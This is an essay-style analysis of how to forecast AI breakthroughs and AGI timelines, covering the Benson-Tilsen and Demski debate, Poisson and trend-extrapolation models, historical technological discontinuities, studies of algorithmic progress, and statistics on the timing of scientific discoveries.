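In 2025, the AI safety researchers Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski debated how much remained to be discovered in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* The exchange began because Demski put the chance of a decisive milestone by 2030 at 50% to 60%, and Benson-Tilsen could not see how anyone could be so confident.

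Benson-Tilsen and Demski used different words for the milestone. Benson-Tilsen's earlier essay *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* defines AGI as something that has very large effects on the world by the same sort of route as humanity does. Demski was willing to call the models of 2025 AGI, and used "ASI" for a really dangerous system that can do almost anything better than people can.

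Benson-Tilsen thinks such a system probably needs several more algorithmic ideas, of a kind that most researchers never have and a lucky researcher has once. He saw no strong evidence that the field already had most of them, so he concluded that the forecast should be spread over a long period. He did not take steady improvement as a sign that few ideas were missing. He argued that if the number of horses pulling a carriage doubled from one to two to four to eight, nobody should expect a horse-drawn carriage that could tow a skyscraper. Vehicles did become far more powerful, but only after people had invented several other technologies. He gave AI companies' existing line of work less than a 4% chance of leading to AGI by 2030.

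Demski expected the missing ideas to be smaller. He counted the chat training behind ChatGPT in 2022 and the reasoning models of 2024 as two major changes in training method, which suggested one every two years. He thought AI might reach his milestone by 2030 if one or two more such changes produced research assistants capable of major innovation, or if scaling alone did so before the money ran out around 2028. He also thought AI research had long been limited by implementation rather than ideas. Graduate students might take thirty years to build what a professor envisioned, and AI that could do the programming might cut that to weeks. By the end of the exchange he had lowered his estimate from 50% to about 30%.

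If shifts come at random at Demski's rate, the chance of at least one in five years is 92%, the chance of at least two is 71%, and the chance of at least five is only 11%. Each figure is an upper limit, since the last shift must come early enough to take effect. His forecast therefore depends mostly on how many shifts are needed. Benson-Tilsen would reject the rate as well, because he doubts that the companies' shifts count towards the goal at all.

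Benson-Tilsen also asked whether Demski's yearly probability would fall sharply after 2030 or stay at 10%, like repeated draws from an urn. Demski expected a fall, partly because growth in spending would have to slow and partly because failure by then would be evidence against deep learning itself. Benson-Tilsen accepted that the probability could decline, but not suddenly, because new resources take time to reach the right projects and a new insight may need further small inventions before it becomes useful. The effects of both should therefore spread over many years.

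A third participant, Mateusz Bagiński, compared progress to a game of whack-a-mole, in which a sceptic names a shortcoming, an optimist suggests a fix, and the sceptic names another. He argued that at some point the optimist should expect shortcomings that nobody has named yet. Demski answered that researchers improving AI can fail as often as they like and try again. That is a good reason to expect them to succeed eventually but, as Bagiński replied, a much weaker reason to expect it by 2030, because a limited time allows only a limited number of tries.

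### When nobody can count the steps

Defenders of a constant rate can accept that breakthroughs have prerequisites. They reply that nobody can reliably tell how many remain, and that a forecaster cannot use the rising hazard without this number.

The wait for a breakthrough can be memoryless even if the breakthrough depends on earlier ones. Take the earlier example, with steps arriving at a rate of 0.3 a year, but suppose that each completed step has a one-in-three chance of being the last. The average is still three steps and ten years, but the hazard is always 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1 a year, so the wait is exactly memoryless. The only change from the earlier example, where the hazard rose, is that people don't know how many steps there are until they finish.

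In that world, "ten years away" is the right forecast both before and after a breakthrough that everyone agreed was necessary, because each solution is as likely as the last to uncover another problem. Bagiński's moles behave much like this. If forecasters are also unsure how fast the steps come, a long wait lowers their estimate of the speed and may even lower the hazard rate they should use.

Past attempts to count the steps remaining in AI are not encouraging. Within three years, Wentworth thought one large shift was missing, Demski thought one or two smaller ones might be enough, and Benson-Tilsen thought the field needed several deep ideas. One commenter on the 2025 exchange called continual learning and long-term memory close to the only bottleneck for language models. Benson-Tilsen objected that people keep saying "we just need X" without showing that nothing else is missing. People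 can also overcount, as when continual learning turned out not to be a prerequisite for useful agents.

Still, the reply holds only to the extent that people don't know how much work remains. A constant one-in-three chance assumes that they learn nothing about this from the steps they complete, but sometimes they do. Another commenter, Cole Wyeth, thought language models lacked competent agency, and said that success on realistic software tasks lasting 8 to 16 hours would change his mind. By July 2026 the best models often completed tasks of that length. People can dispute how realistic those tasks were, but someone who had named that step in advance should have shortened their forecast when it happened, which a constant rate doesn't allow.

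## The view that many small advances matter more than rare breakthroughs

Many forecasters doubt that a few large steps decide when a milestone arrives. They think progress is mostly the sum of many small advances, few of which anyone outside the field would notice. Each advance may come at random, but the total grows steadily, so on this view extending the trend gives a better forecast than counting the large steps still missing.

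### Why many random advances add up to a smooth trend

Suppose small advances arrive as a Poisson process, 100 a decade on average, and each adds one point to some measure of progress. The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its mean, so a typical decade brings 100 points, give or take 10. If progress instead comes from breakthroughs worth 100 points each, arriving at an average of one per decade, the average is still 100 points, but the standard deviation is also 100, and 37% of decades bring no progress.

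With n equal advances expected, the relative spread (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is √n/n, or 1/√n.

Advances in AI often multiply earlier gains. For example, one change might halve the cost of training a model, and another might cut it by a further tenth. The logarithms of such gains add up, so the reasoning still holds, and steady progress then looks like exponential growth.

Averaging over many small advances removes only the luck that affects each one independently. If they all depend on the same research budget, a budget cut slows them all at once, however many there are.

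### When a few advances make up most of the total

Real advances differ in size. If μ is the average size and m is the average of the squared sizes, the relative spread is:

√m / (μ√n)

Suppose 99 advances in every 100 are worth one point and the other is worth 100 points. Then μ = 1.99 and m = 100.99, which makes the total about five times as uncertain as with equal advances:

| Advances expected | Relative spread, equal sizes | Relative spread, one in 100 is worth 100 |
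|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 16% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

Half of progress comes from the large advances, so the total progress from a hundred of these unequal advances is about as unpredictable as the total from four equal ones. At 100 advances a decade, of which one is large on average, 37% of decades have no large advance, and progress in those decades averages half the usual amount.

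Averaging reduces the relative spread of total progress even less if sizes are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous advances are rare but not rare enough to ignore. In a power law, for example, the chance of an advance larger than x is proportional to x^(−α). If α is between 1 and 2, the average squared size is infinite, and the relative spread typically shrinks as n^(1/α − 1), where n is the number of advances. With α = 1.5, a hundred times as many advances cut the spread by a factor of 4.6 rather than 10. With α below 1, the largest advance remains a substantial part of the total no matter how many there are.

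AI developers describe advances of very unequal size. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), by the researcher Steven Byrnes, quotes Dario Amodei on the gains companies find in what they can get from the same computing power. These are frequently about 1.2 times, sometimes about 2 times, and once in a while about 10 times. On a logarithmic scale, one tenfold gain is worth about 13 of the smallest gains. Tenfold gains would therefore contribute more in total if there were more than about one for every 13 of the smallest, but "once in a while" is too vague to show whether there are.

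### Do trend-breaking breakthroughs become rarer?

Ryan Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, expects breakthroughs that lift progress above the existing trend to become rarer as the field grows. He attributes this to the law of large numbers.

Suppose that all advances are equal and that a year breaks the trend if it has at least 50% more advances than average. A field that averages four advances a year breaks the trend in 21% of years. With an average of 16 the chance is 4%, and with an average of 100 it is about one in 500,000.

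Greenblatt added that heavy tails complicate the argument, and a power law gives an idea of how much. A field that grows k times larger makes k times as many advances a year, but an advance must now be k times as big to stand out against the total. Advances that big are k^(−α) times as common, so the yearly number of trend-breaking breakthroughs changes by a factor of:

k × k^(−α) = k^(1−α)

If the field grows fourfold, such breakthroughs become a quarter as frequent when α = 2 and half as frequent when α = 1.5, but only 13% less frequent when α = 1.1. Greenblatt is probably right about the direction, but we can't say how strong the effect is without a measurement of α for AI research. The number of breakthroughs above any fixed size can still rise with effort.

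### New paradigms that continue the old trend

Scott Alexander also recommends extending the trend, but for a different reason. He argues on Astral Codex Ten that new paradigms have proved useful when an old one stopped improving with scale. While language models still improve with scale, AI companies have little reason to risk money on an alternative. If scaling ever fails, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try ideas that researchers have already proposed. Progress would then resume where it stopped. He therefore thinks extrapolation may work even if language models can't become AGI.

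This works only if a usable alternative exists before anyone needs it. Suppose alternatives appear at an average rate of one per decade and companies ignore them while the transformer still works well enough. After nine years, there is a 59% chance that at least one is available. If none is, the field has to wait another ten years on average, far longer than a few months.

Some trends have stopped. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) recounts how Egyptian builders raised the record height for a structure from about 13 metres to 146.5 metres in roughly a century. Nobody then built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. AI companies have much stronger commercial reasons to continue than the pharaohs' successors did, but that doesn't guarantee they will find a new paradigm quickly.

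### How often technologies jump

Katja Grace was writing about AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), which searched history for sudden jumps. It covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to chess programs, and measures each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a measure stands at 600, has been rising by two a year, and reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress in five years, which counts as a 95-year discontinuity.

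The researchers found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years, from 63 events. Only ten events, including the atomic bomb, caused a jump of a century or more that clearly broke with the past trend. Weight for weight, explosives had gone from about half to twice the power of TNT over roughly a thousand years, and an early nuclear weapon was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

About a third of the trends had at least one of these large, clear jumps. On average, such jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress and occurred at a rate of 0.001 per trend per year. The researchers had chosen trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat their figures as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* found no convincing reason to expect large jumps more often in AI than in other technologies, but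 left the question open.

That is weaker support for gradual progress than it looks, because a jump measured in years of earlier progress has to be very large to count in a fast-moving field. For years, the length of software tasks that AI could complete doubled about every seven months, according to METR. At that pace, a ten-year jump would mean a 145,000-fold improvement in a single step. An advance that delivered one year's progress overnight would upset many forecasts without coming close to the project's threshold. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that drew much of the field into deep learning, did not pass it either. A rate of 0.001 a year for jumps worth a century of progress is therefore compatible with one trend-breaking AI breakthrough per decade.

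For *A prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list because he wanted a sample that nobody had selected for sudden jumps in progress. Judging mostly from each technology's Wikipedia entry, he thought 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one, and 18 probably had none. He called 12 of the discontinuities big (24% of the sample), and guessed that a closer study would confirm about four as large and clear by AI Impacts' standard.

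For technologies that had a big jump, Sempere estimated a rate of about 1% a year, five times the rate AI Impacts found in trends with at least one large, clear jump. Much of the difference comes from the starting date. For the 1% estimate, Sempere left out printing and counted from 1750 or the technology's start, whichever was later. When he counted from each technology's first mention, often thousands of years ago, he got about 0.1% a year. The modern rate of 1% is more relevant to AI, but it is based on one person's quick judgments.

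Small advances can also produce a sudden jump in the measure people care about. Aircraft became faster and flew further every year after 1903, but they could not set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly the whole way. Two pilots did so in 1919, averaging about four times the speed of the fastest liners. A forecaster who tracked the range of aircraft would have expected this jump, which would have looked like a breakthrough to anyone tracking only crossing times.

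The economist Robin Hanson proposed a way to check whether AI progress is unusually "lumpy", meaning that it comes in a few large pieces. On his blog Overcoming Bias in 2018, he argued that most of the value in innovation usually comes from many small innovations. He said one large gain, such as the Go program AlphaGo Zero, should change that view no more than one large earthquake changes estimates of how earthquakes vary in size, though two in a row would be stronger evidence of lumpiness.

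Hanson's test uses citations per paper, which in most fields follow the same lognormal curve after adjustment for the field's average. He reasoned that if progress in machine learning came in larger lumps than in other research, its citations should be more unequal. He expected to find little difference. But a match would show only that AI resembles other fields, which may themselves be lumpy. Hanson also acknowledged, though he thought it unlikely, that citations could depend on a paper's rank within its field instead of the size of its advance. All fields would then show the same curve, however lumpy their progress was.

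### A contest to train a small model faster

The best public record of small advances in AI is the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as fast as possible on eight chips. According to an early count, 21 separate changes had cut the training time 15-fold. According to METR (2026), by March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records in under two years and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. The average record reduced the time by 4% to 5%.

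A METR researcher used an AI tool to classify each record by how original its idea was. Changes that were shallow or needed only moderate expertise together produced a 21-fold speed-up. Deep ideas and breakthroughs added the remaining factor of about 1.5. The most original ideas did not always bring the largest gains, as one contributor got a 30% speed-up mainly by switching to a newly released software library. The contest also produced at least one idea that METR rated a breakthrough, an optimiser called Muon that developers later used in large models.

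The record omits failed attempts, so it can't show how much work each gain took. A more serious limitation is that contestants begin with a transformer and keep the model small, so a replacement for the transformer, or a method that helps only in large models, would hardly show up in this contest.

### Where AI's efficiency gains came from

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, studied a longer period and found that a few changes produced most of the gain. Earlier research had estimated that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The team removed improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more computing power it then needed. Most gains were modest, and they overlapped, so all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement over the older LSTM design,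 although multiplying the separate gains would suggest 21.7-fold.

The team then trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. Extrapolating to 2023 computing budgets, the team estimated that switching to the transformer produced a 352-fold gain. Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to how developers balance model size against training data, contributed another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that the team could reconstruct. Even if small changes supplied all the rest of the 22,000-fold estimate, the two would still make up nearly three-quarters of it.

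These results also show how one breakthrough can produce a smooth curve. The transformer's estimated advantage over the LSTM was about 77-fold with the computing power of 2017, well below the figure for 2023. As developers used more computing power each year, the advantage kept growing without any new idea. A smooth trend is therefore weak evidence that many small advances produced it. The dependence on scale is also a problem for Alexander's argument, because companies could test the right replacement at small scale, see little benefit, and reject it.

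The largest models in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho objects that the headline results extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude of computing power. The two changes still accounted for most of the gain when the team varied the key difference in scaling by 25% either way, so the ranking is more believable than the exact multipliers. The study also stops in 2023, before reasoning models.

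Ho suspects that better training data explains much of the progress usually credited to algorithms. An experiment in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, supports him at small scale. It tested combinations of public model designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Newer data improved efficiency 12-fold, and newer designs improved it 3.7-fold. Better data comes largely from patient work on collecting and filtering text, which fits the view that progress comes from many small advances. But clean data probably helps small models most, and the experiment starts after the transformer's arrival, so it can't show how the transformer compares with better data.

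In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach compared his team's results with the speedrun and found that none of the speedrun's changes clearly became more valuable with scale. Small changes can therefore account for most of the progress within one design at one size, while a rare change of design accounts for most of it over a decade in which computing power grows enormously.

### When to extend a curve and when to count breakthroughs

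A forecaster can test a trend by removing its largest advances and seeing how much remains. The speedrun would still have had a 21-fold speed-up without any of its deep ideas or breakthroughs. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, removing the transformer lowers the yearly efficiency gain from about 2.1-fold to 1.2-fold. A forecaster who extends that longer trend for another decade is assuming that the transformer will keep yielding gains at larger scales or that something comparable will replace it.

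For the next year or two, extending the curve usually works better, because past breakthroughs are still producing gains and companies have already planned much of their spending. Over longer periods, some sources of small gains run out. Byrnes points out that software can't use more than 100% of a chip's capacity, which limits the gains from using chips more fully. A forecaster who expects such limits should estimate how often the field finds new sources of gains, and a breakthrough rate is one way to do that.

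Forecasters can also combine the two methods if they count only breakthroughs big enough to beat the trend. Suppose a trend will reach a milestone in six years, and breakthroughs that would bring it immediately arrive on average once per decade. There is a 45% chance that a breakthrough comes first, and the average wait falls from six years to 4.5. But if the milestone needs an ability that the trend doesn't measure, extending the trend gives no date for it, and the forecast depends on how often breakthroughs come and how many are needed.

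## How often breakthroughs have come, and how regularly

Forecasters who use a breakthrough rate usually take it from history. They have to estimate the average interval between breakthroughs and judge whether the rate has been steady enough for that average to apply to the coming years. AI's history is too short to settle either point, so most of the evidence on steadiness comes from other fields.

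### Three rates from one list

Scott Alexander's essay on new paradigms for Astral Codex Ten lists the landmark discoveries that led to today's language models. They are neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (a network with extra layers between input and output) in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and reasoning models in 2024. The rate depends heavily on which entries a forecaster counts:

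| Entries counted | Period | Number | Average interval | 95% range for the average interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole list | 1950–2026 | 6 | 13 years | 6 to 35 years |
| Everything after deep learning | 2010–2026 | 3 | 5 years | 2 to 26 years |
| Neural networks, deep learning and the transformer | 1950–2026 | 3 | 25 years | 9 to 123 years |

Alexander doesn't rank the entries, so the choice of the three largest is a judgment. One breakthrough per decade lies inside all three ranges.

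The software entrepreneur Steve Newman gave a higher rate in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (2025). He thought that breakthroughs on the scale of transformers and reasoning models come only "every few years". That rate fits the period since 2010, but an average interval of three or four years is too short for the whole list.

Newman thought AGI would arrive within three or four years only if the field made at least one breakthrough a year as large as the first reasoning models. He defined AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people at more than 95% of economic activity. If such breakthroughs average one every four years, the chance of three or more in three years is 4%, and if they average one per decade, it is 0.4%. Newman had counted one major breakthrough in the roughly two years between OpenAI's GPT-4 and o3 models, and at that rate the chance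 is still only 19%.

### How much three events can show

Suppose a field has had three breakthroughs in thirty years. The obvious estimate of the underlying rate is one per decade, but a much higher or lower rate could also have produced three by chance.

The limits are the rates at which three breakthroughs in thirty years would be surprisingly many or surprisingly few. If the expected number were 0.62, three or more would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 8.77, three or fewer would be equally rare. Dividing thirty years by each number gives average intervals of 48 years and 3.4 years, and any average between them is compatible with the record at the 95% level.

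Forecasters at opposite ends of that range would put the chance of a breakthrough in the next ten years at 19% and 95%.

The range narrows slowly as the record grows:

| Record | 95% range for the average interval |
|---|---|
| 3 breakthroughs in 30 years | 3.4 to 48 years |
| 10 in 100 years | 5.4 to 21 years |
| 30 in 300 years | 7.0 to 15 years |
| 100 in 1,000 years | 8.2 to 12 years |

AI's history of about seventy years is too short to estimate the average interval between breakthroughs to within a factor of two. These ranges are also too narrow, because they assume that the rate was constant and that everyone agrees on what counts as a breakthrough.

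### Where the count starts and ends

People often start counting at a famous breakthrough and include it in the total, which makes the rate look too high. If the true rate is one per decade, the ten years after a breakthrough will contain one more on average. Including the first breakthrough raises that average to two, which doubles the estimated rate.

Counting over a period that both starts and ends at a breakthrough overstates the rate even more. If breakthroughs come once every ten years on average, a ten-year period with one at each end contains three on average, which suggests one every 3.3 years. Alexander's list has four entries from 2010 to 2024, or one every 3.5 years, but the three gaps between them average 4.7 years.

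A count that stops at the latest breakthrough also leaves out the current wait. This matters because long gaps are more likely than short ones to be unfinished when someone makes the count. Newman's two-year period has a mild form of this problem, since he was writing just after OpenAI announced o3, when the breakthrough behind it was recent.

The remedy is to choose the start and end dates for reasons unrelated to the breakthroughs, such as the founding of the field and today's date. A forecaster who has to start at a breakthrough should leave that breakthrough out of the count, as in the second row of the table of rates.

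### How a size threshold can create acceleration

Suppose a field's first advance takes ten years and is worth 16 points of progress. The second takes five years and is worth 8 points. The next three take 3.3, 2.5 and 2 years and are worth 4, 2 and 1 points. Someone who counts every advance worth at least one point will find that breakthroughs have become five times as frequent, yet progress has slowed from 1.6 points a year to 0.5. If the next advance is worth half a point, it won't count, and the field will seem to have suddenly stopped.

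People remember recent advances better, so they can lower the threshold for them without noticing. Under the power laws considered in the previous section, with an exponent of 1.5, halving the size threshold multiplies the number of advances above it by 2.8. A list that uses half the threshold for the past decade will therefore show the rate almost tripling even if the true rate is constant.

Alexander's list may have this problem. He argues that the time between advances usually stays roughly constant in growing fields, but the gaps in his list run from 43 years down to two. Four of the six entries fall in the last 16 of 76 years. If advances came at a constant rate, the chance of at least four falling in that period would be about 2%, which looks like good evidence of acceleration.

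But the list leaves out backpropagation, the method for training multi-layer networks that became widely known in 1986, and the LSTM, the 1997 design that transformers later replaced. Adding those two raises the chance to 7%. Both figures make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the 16-year period starts at a breakthrough and an analyst would pick it only after seeing the list. Alexander was also listing the advances that led to one kind of system, so he had no reason to include large advances that led to other kinds. AI breakthroughs may well have become more frequent, but this list isn't enough to show that.

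### Uneven spacing and the average wait

A forecaster who knew the average interval between breakthroughs exactly would still need to know how regular the intervals are. The coefficient of variation (CV) measures this as σ/μ, where μ is the average interval and σ is the standard deviation of the intervals. The CV is 0 for perfectly even spacing and 1 for a memoryless process.

A random moment falls in an interval with a chance proportional to its length, and on average half of that interval is still to come. If X is the length of an interval and E means the average over all intervals, then:

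mean wait = E[X²] / (2μ) = (μ² + σ²) / (2μ) = (μ/2)(1 + CV²)

For an average interval of ten years, this gives:

| Spacing | CV | Mean wait from a random moment |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly even | 0 | 5 years |
| Memoryless | 1 | 10 years |
| Clustered | 2 | 25 years |

To illustrate the last row, suppose five breakthroughs arrive almost together every fifty years. The average interval is still ten years, because four of every five intervals are close to zero and the fifth lasts about fifty years. But almost every random moment falls in one of the long gaps, and the wait from there averages 25 years. The accurate count of one breakthrough per decade would therefore be badly misleading as a forecast.

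If neural networks date from 1955, the breakthroughs on Alexander's list have a mean wait of 17 years and a coefficient of variation (CV) of about 1.2. Adding two debatable entries, backpropagation and the LSTM, breaks up a 43-year gap, which cuts the mean wait by a factor of 2.6, to under seven years, and lowers the CV to about 0.6. We need records with far more events to learn how regular breakthroughs are.

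### A century of great discoveries

The statistical software R includes one such record, a count of "great" inventions and scientific discoveries in each year from 1860 to 1959. Its R Documentation page, *Yearly Numbers of Important Discoveries*, lists the 1975 edition of The World Almanac as the source.

The data contain 310 discoveries in 100 years, a mean of 3.1 a year. The yearly counts have a variance of 5.1. If discoveries followed a Poisson process with a constant rate, the variance would be about 3.1, and one as high as 5.1 would occur less than once in 10,000 tries. This is strong evidence against a constant yearly rate.

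Most of the excess variation comes from slow changes in the rate of discovery. The 1880s had 52 discoveries, including 12 in 1885 alone, while the 1950s had only 12. Allowing each decade its own rate leaves only about 20% more variation than a Poisson process would give, and chance alone would produce that much about one time in ten. Within a decade, then, the great discoveries on this list arrived almost as randomly as a memoryless process predicts.

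The data also show how much the underlying rate must have varied. When a Poisson process has a varying rate, the variance of the counts equals the mean count plus the variance of the rate. Here the rate's variance is 5.1 − 3.1 = 2.0, so its standard deviation is 1.4 discoveries a year, or about 45% of the mean.

Some of this variation probably reflects the almanac's editors rather than science. Few historians would call the 1950s, which brought the structure of DNA, the least productive decade of the century. The editors may have been slow to recognise recent discoveries as great. Lists of AI breakthroughs have the opposite bias. The editors also fitted the whole list into four pages. An editor who picks the greatest discoveries of each period will find a similar number in most periods, even if research has grown enormously.

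### Do major innovations come in waves?

Economists have studied this question for longer, because some believed that major innovations cluster about every fifty years and drive long waves of growth. They usually credit the idea to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, though he never stated it in that form.

Early tests had basic flaws. Silverberg (2003) explains in *Long Waves* that one pair of researchers used tests designed for normally distributed data, although yearly counts of rare events are not normally distributed. The pair also divided history into periods they had already identified as busy or quiet, which makes random ups and downs look like real differences. Another study combined several lists and counted an innovation more than once if it appeared in more than one of them.

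Silverberg and Verspagen (2003), in *Breaking the waves*, built a new series from the earlier lists, counting each innovation once, at its earliest date. They used Poisson regression to fit a smooth trend to the expected number of innovations per year, then tested whether the counts varied around that trend more than expected from a Poisson process.

The counts did vary more than that. The best model combined a curved trend with a negative binomial distribution, which results when the Poisson rate varies randomly from year to year. But the tests found no regular period in the clusters and no tendency for one busy period to trigger another. Silverberg and Verspagen concluded that people who attributed long waves to clusters of innovation had "stretched the statistical evidence too far".

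A busy year doesn't make the next year more likely to be busy, so forecasters can't tell in advance when a cluster like this will start or end. The result also counts against the view that breakthroughs trigger one another, at least across the whole economy. Discoveries within one field could still trigger one another without the effect showing in the economy-wide count.

In earlier work, Silverberg and a colleague estimated that the rate of major innovations grew by 0.5% to 1% a year, or about 5% to 10% a decade. Assuming a constant rate would add little error to a ten-year forecast for such a series, even though the assumption is wrong. Research effort in AI is growing quickly, so its rate of breakthroughs could depart from a constant much sooner.

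Some researchers see regular cycles in these clusters. In *Cycles in basic innovations*, de Groot and Franses (2005) fitted repeating waves to yearly counts from 1764 to 1976 and found cycles of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. The 61-year cycle fits into that period only about three and a half times. Five waves of different lengths can also match many of the ups and downs in a random series, so the result would be convincing if the same waves predicted innovations after 1976.

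How regularly breakthroughs seem to come may depend on whether they are dated by when they were invented or when they were put into practice. According to Silverberg, the economist Gerhard Mensch found that inventions were spread more randomly through time than innovations, which are inventions put into practice. Mensch thought businesses ignored new inventions while old technologies were still profitable, then took up several at once in bad times. A list that dates the transformer to 2017 could therefore show a different pattern from one that dates it to ChatGPT's release in 2022.

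### Many people, each with a small chance

A yearly count combines the number of attempts with the chance that each one succeeds. Some researchers have studied the attempts separately.

In the 1970s, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton fitted a Poisson distribution to multiple discoveries, meaning ideas that two or more people reached independently, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus. Of 579 such cases, 449 had two discoverers, 104 had three and 18 had four. A Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.8 discoverers per idea predicts 435, 116 and 23. These counts are close to what we would expect if many people work on a problem and each has a small, independent chance of solving it.

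This model also implies that 45% of the ideas within reach go undiscovered, and that about a third of those found have more than one discoverer. A third is far too high for ordinary research. New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts to measure the share and puts it at around 2% to 3% of papers. In structural biology, where scientists register their results before publishing, two or more teams had independently worked on 2.9% of proteins. For US patents the share was about 0.02%. Famous ideas attract more people, so Simonton's mean of 0.8 applies only to the kind of discovery that ends up on lists.

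Simonton's fit is good evidence that luck plays a large part in who finds an idea. But he counted how many people discovered each idea, not the years between ideas, so his fit provides no evidence that ideas arrive at a constant yearly rate.

### When a scientist's best paper comes

If each attempt has the same chance of great success, a scientist's best work should be equally likely to come anywhere in their list of publications. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016) by identifying each scientist's most cited paper, counting citations in the ten years after publication. The main sample was 2,887 physicists (EASE, *Evolution of impact and productivity*, 2017), and the team repeated the analysis in other disciplines.

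A scientist's most cited paper was equally likely to be any of their papers, from the first to the last. The physicist Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, and the chemist John Fenn won his for work published late in his career, after Yale had forced him to retire. The papers just before a scientist's most cited one were cited no more than usual.

The pattern is quite different when measured in years, with most scientists publishing their most cited paper within the first twenty years of their careers. To find out why, the team randomly shuffled the citation counts among each scientist's papers but kept the publication dates. The shuffled careers had the same peak as the real ones. Scientists are more likely to publish their most cited paper in years when they publish more, because each paper is another chance at a highly cited one.

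The team found that scientists differ in a fairly stable factor, Q, that multiplies the impact of everything they publish. A scientist with a high Q has a better chance of writing a great paper each time, but no one can predict which paper it will be.

In *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, Simkin (2021) doubts that Q has to reflect ability. Studies of repeated misprints suggest that scientists copy about 80% of their citations from other papers' reference lists, so a paper can become famous largely because citations to it are copied. Simkin shows that an improved model of random copying could also explain the findings. This weakens citations as a measure of breakthroughs, but the timing of the most cited paper would still be largely a matter of chance.

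### Do failures make success more likely?

*Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) compares two simple theories of what happens before a success. If success is pure chance, later attempts should be no better than earlier ones, and the number of failures in a row should follow an exponential distribution. If people learn from failure, later attempts should improve, and very long runs of failure should be rarer than chance predicts.

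The team used 776,721 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health by 139,091 researchers, along with records of startup companies and terrorist attacks. In all three, the last failure before a success was better than the first attempt (grant applications, for instance, got better scores), although the evidence for startups was weaker. Attempts would not improve like this if success were pure chance. But long runs of failure were more common than chance predicts, which contradicts simple learning.

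Their explanation is that some people build on enough of their earlier attempts to improve steadily, while others keep changing things that already worked. In their model, a small difference in how many past attempts someone draws on determines which group they end up in. The two groups scored similarly on their first attempt. By the second failure they had begun to separate, because people who would eventually succeed were trying again sooner each time.

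When an observer can't tell the groups apart, a long run of failures suggests that the applicant is in the group that isn't improving, which supports lowering an estimated rate after a long wait. But winning a grant is much easier than making a breakthrough, and many applicants succeed with ideas that have little impact. The study shows that attempts by the same person are not independent, but it is weaker evidence about a field in which thousands of people try different things.

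### Some problems never yield

Rates also differ between problems. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, traced the history of methods for solving standard computing problems. VentureBeat's *Improved algorithms may be more important for AI performance than faster hardware* reports that they used 57 textbooks and more than 1,110 research papers to cover 113 "algorithm families". A family contains all the methods for one problem, such as sorting a list. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, an earlier draft of the study, counts 25 sorting algorithms.

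About half the algorithm families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved so much that people could use them in new ways. For problems of moderate size, 30% to 43% of families had gained at least as much from better algorithms as from better hardware.

The average breakthrough rate across all 113 families would describe few of them. For some problems, the first good algorithm was already close to the best possible, so neither waiting nor effort would bring a breakthrough. Pooling many fields to get more events narrows the error range for the average rate, but the field of interest may be far from average.

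### Steady chances and changing numbers of attempts

Simonton's data on multiple discoveries and Sinatra and colleagues' data on scientific careers both support a roughly independent chance of success on each attempt. The almanac's yearly counts and the series of major innovations are both inconsistent with a constant rate per year. These findings are compatible if the number of attempts changes from year to year with research effort, while the success of each attempt remains random. Sinatra and colleagues found this pattern within individual careers, where chance determined which paper succeeded, so the success was most likely to come in the years when the scientist published the most papers.

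The chance of success per attempt can also change over time. In *Quantifying the Ease of Scientific Discovery*, Arbesman (2011) multiplies the amount of research by the ease of discovery, using size to measure ease. Large mammals and minor planets are easier to find than small ones, and light chemical elements are easier to find than heavy ones. Over more than two centuries, the average size of newly discovered mammals shrank by about 2.6% a year, with a lot of scatter. Biologists still found about 250 new species a decade, because research grew as discovery became harder. Chemists and physicists likewise found about four elements a decade.

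Some fields have a nearly constant yearly rate of discovery, but only while growth in researchers' output offsets the growing difficulty of finding something new. The number of known minor planets instead grew roughly exponentially, as astronomers' output grew faster than the difficulty. A search can also end because nothing is left to find, as when anatomists found the last major organ in the human body, the parathyroid gland, in 1880.

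Assuming a constant rate may cause only a small error in a ten-year forecast, even though the statistical evidence against that assumption is strong. If breakthroughs come at a constant rate of one per decade, the chance of at least one within ten years is 63%. If the coming decade's rate instead follows a gamma distribution with the same average and a standard deviation of 45% of that average, matching the variation in the almanac's yearly rate, the chance is 60%. Not knowing the average rate affects the forecast far more. If the only evidence is three breakthroughs in thirty years, the chance could be anywhere from 19% to 95%.

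## Mathematical conjectures as a test of the constant-rate model

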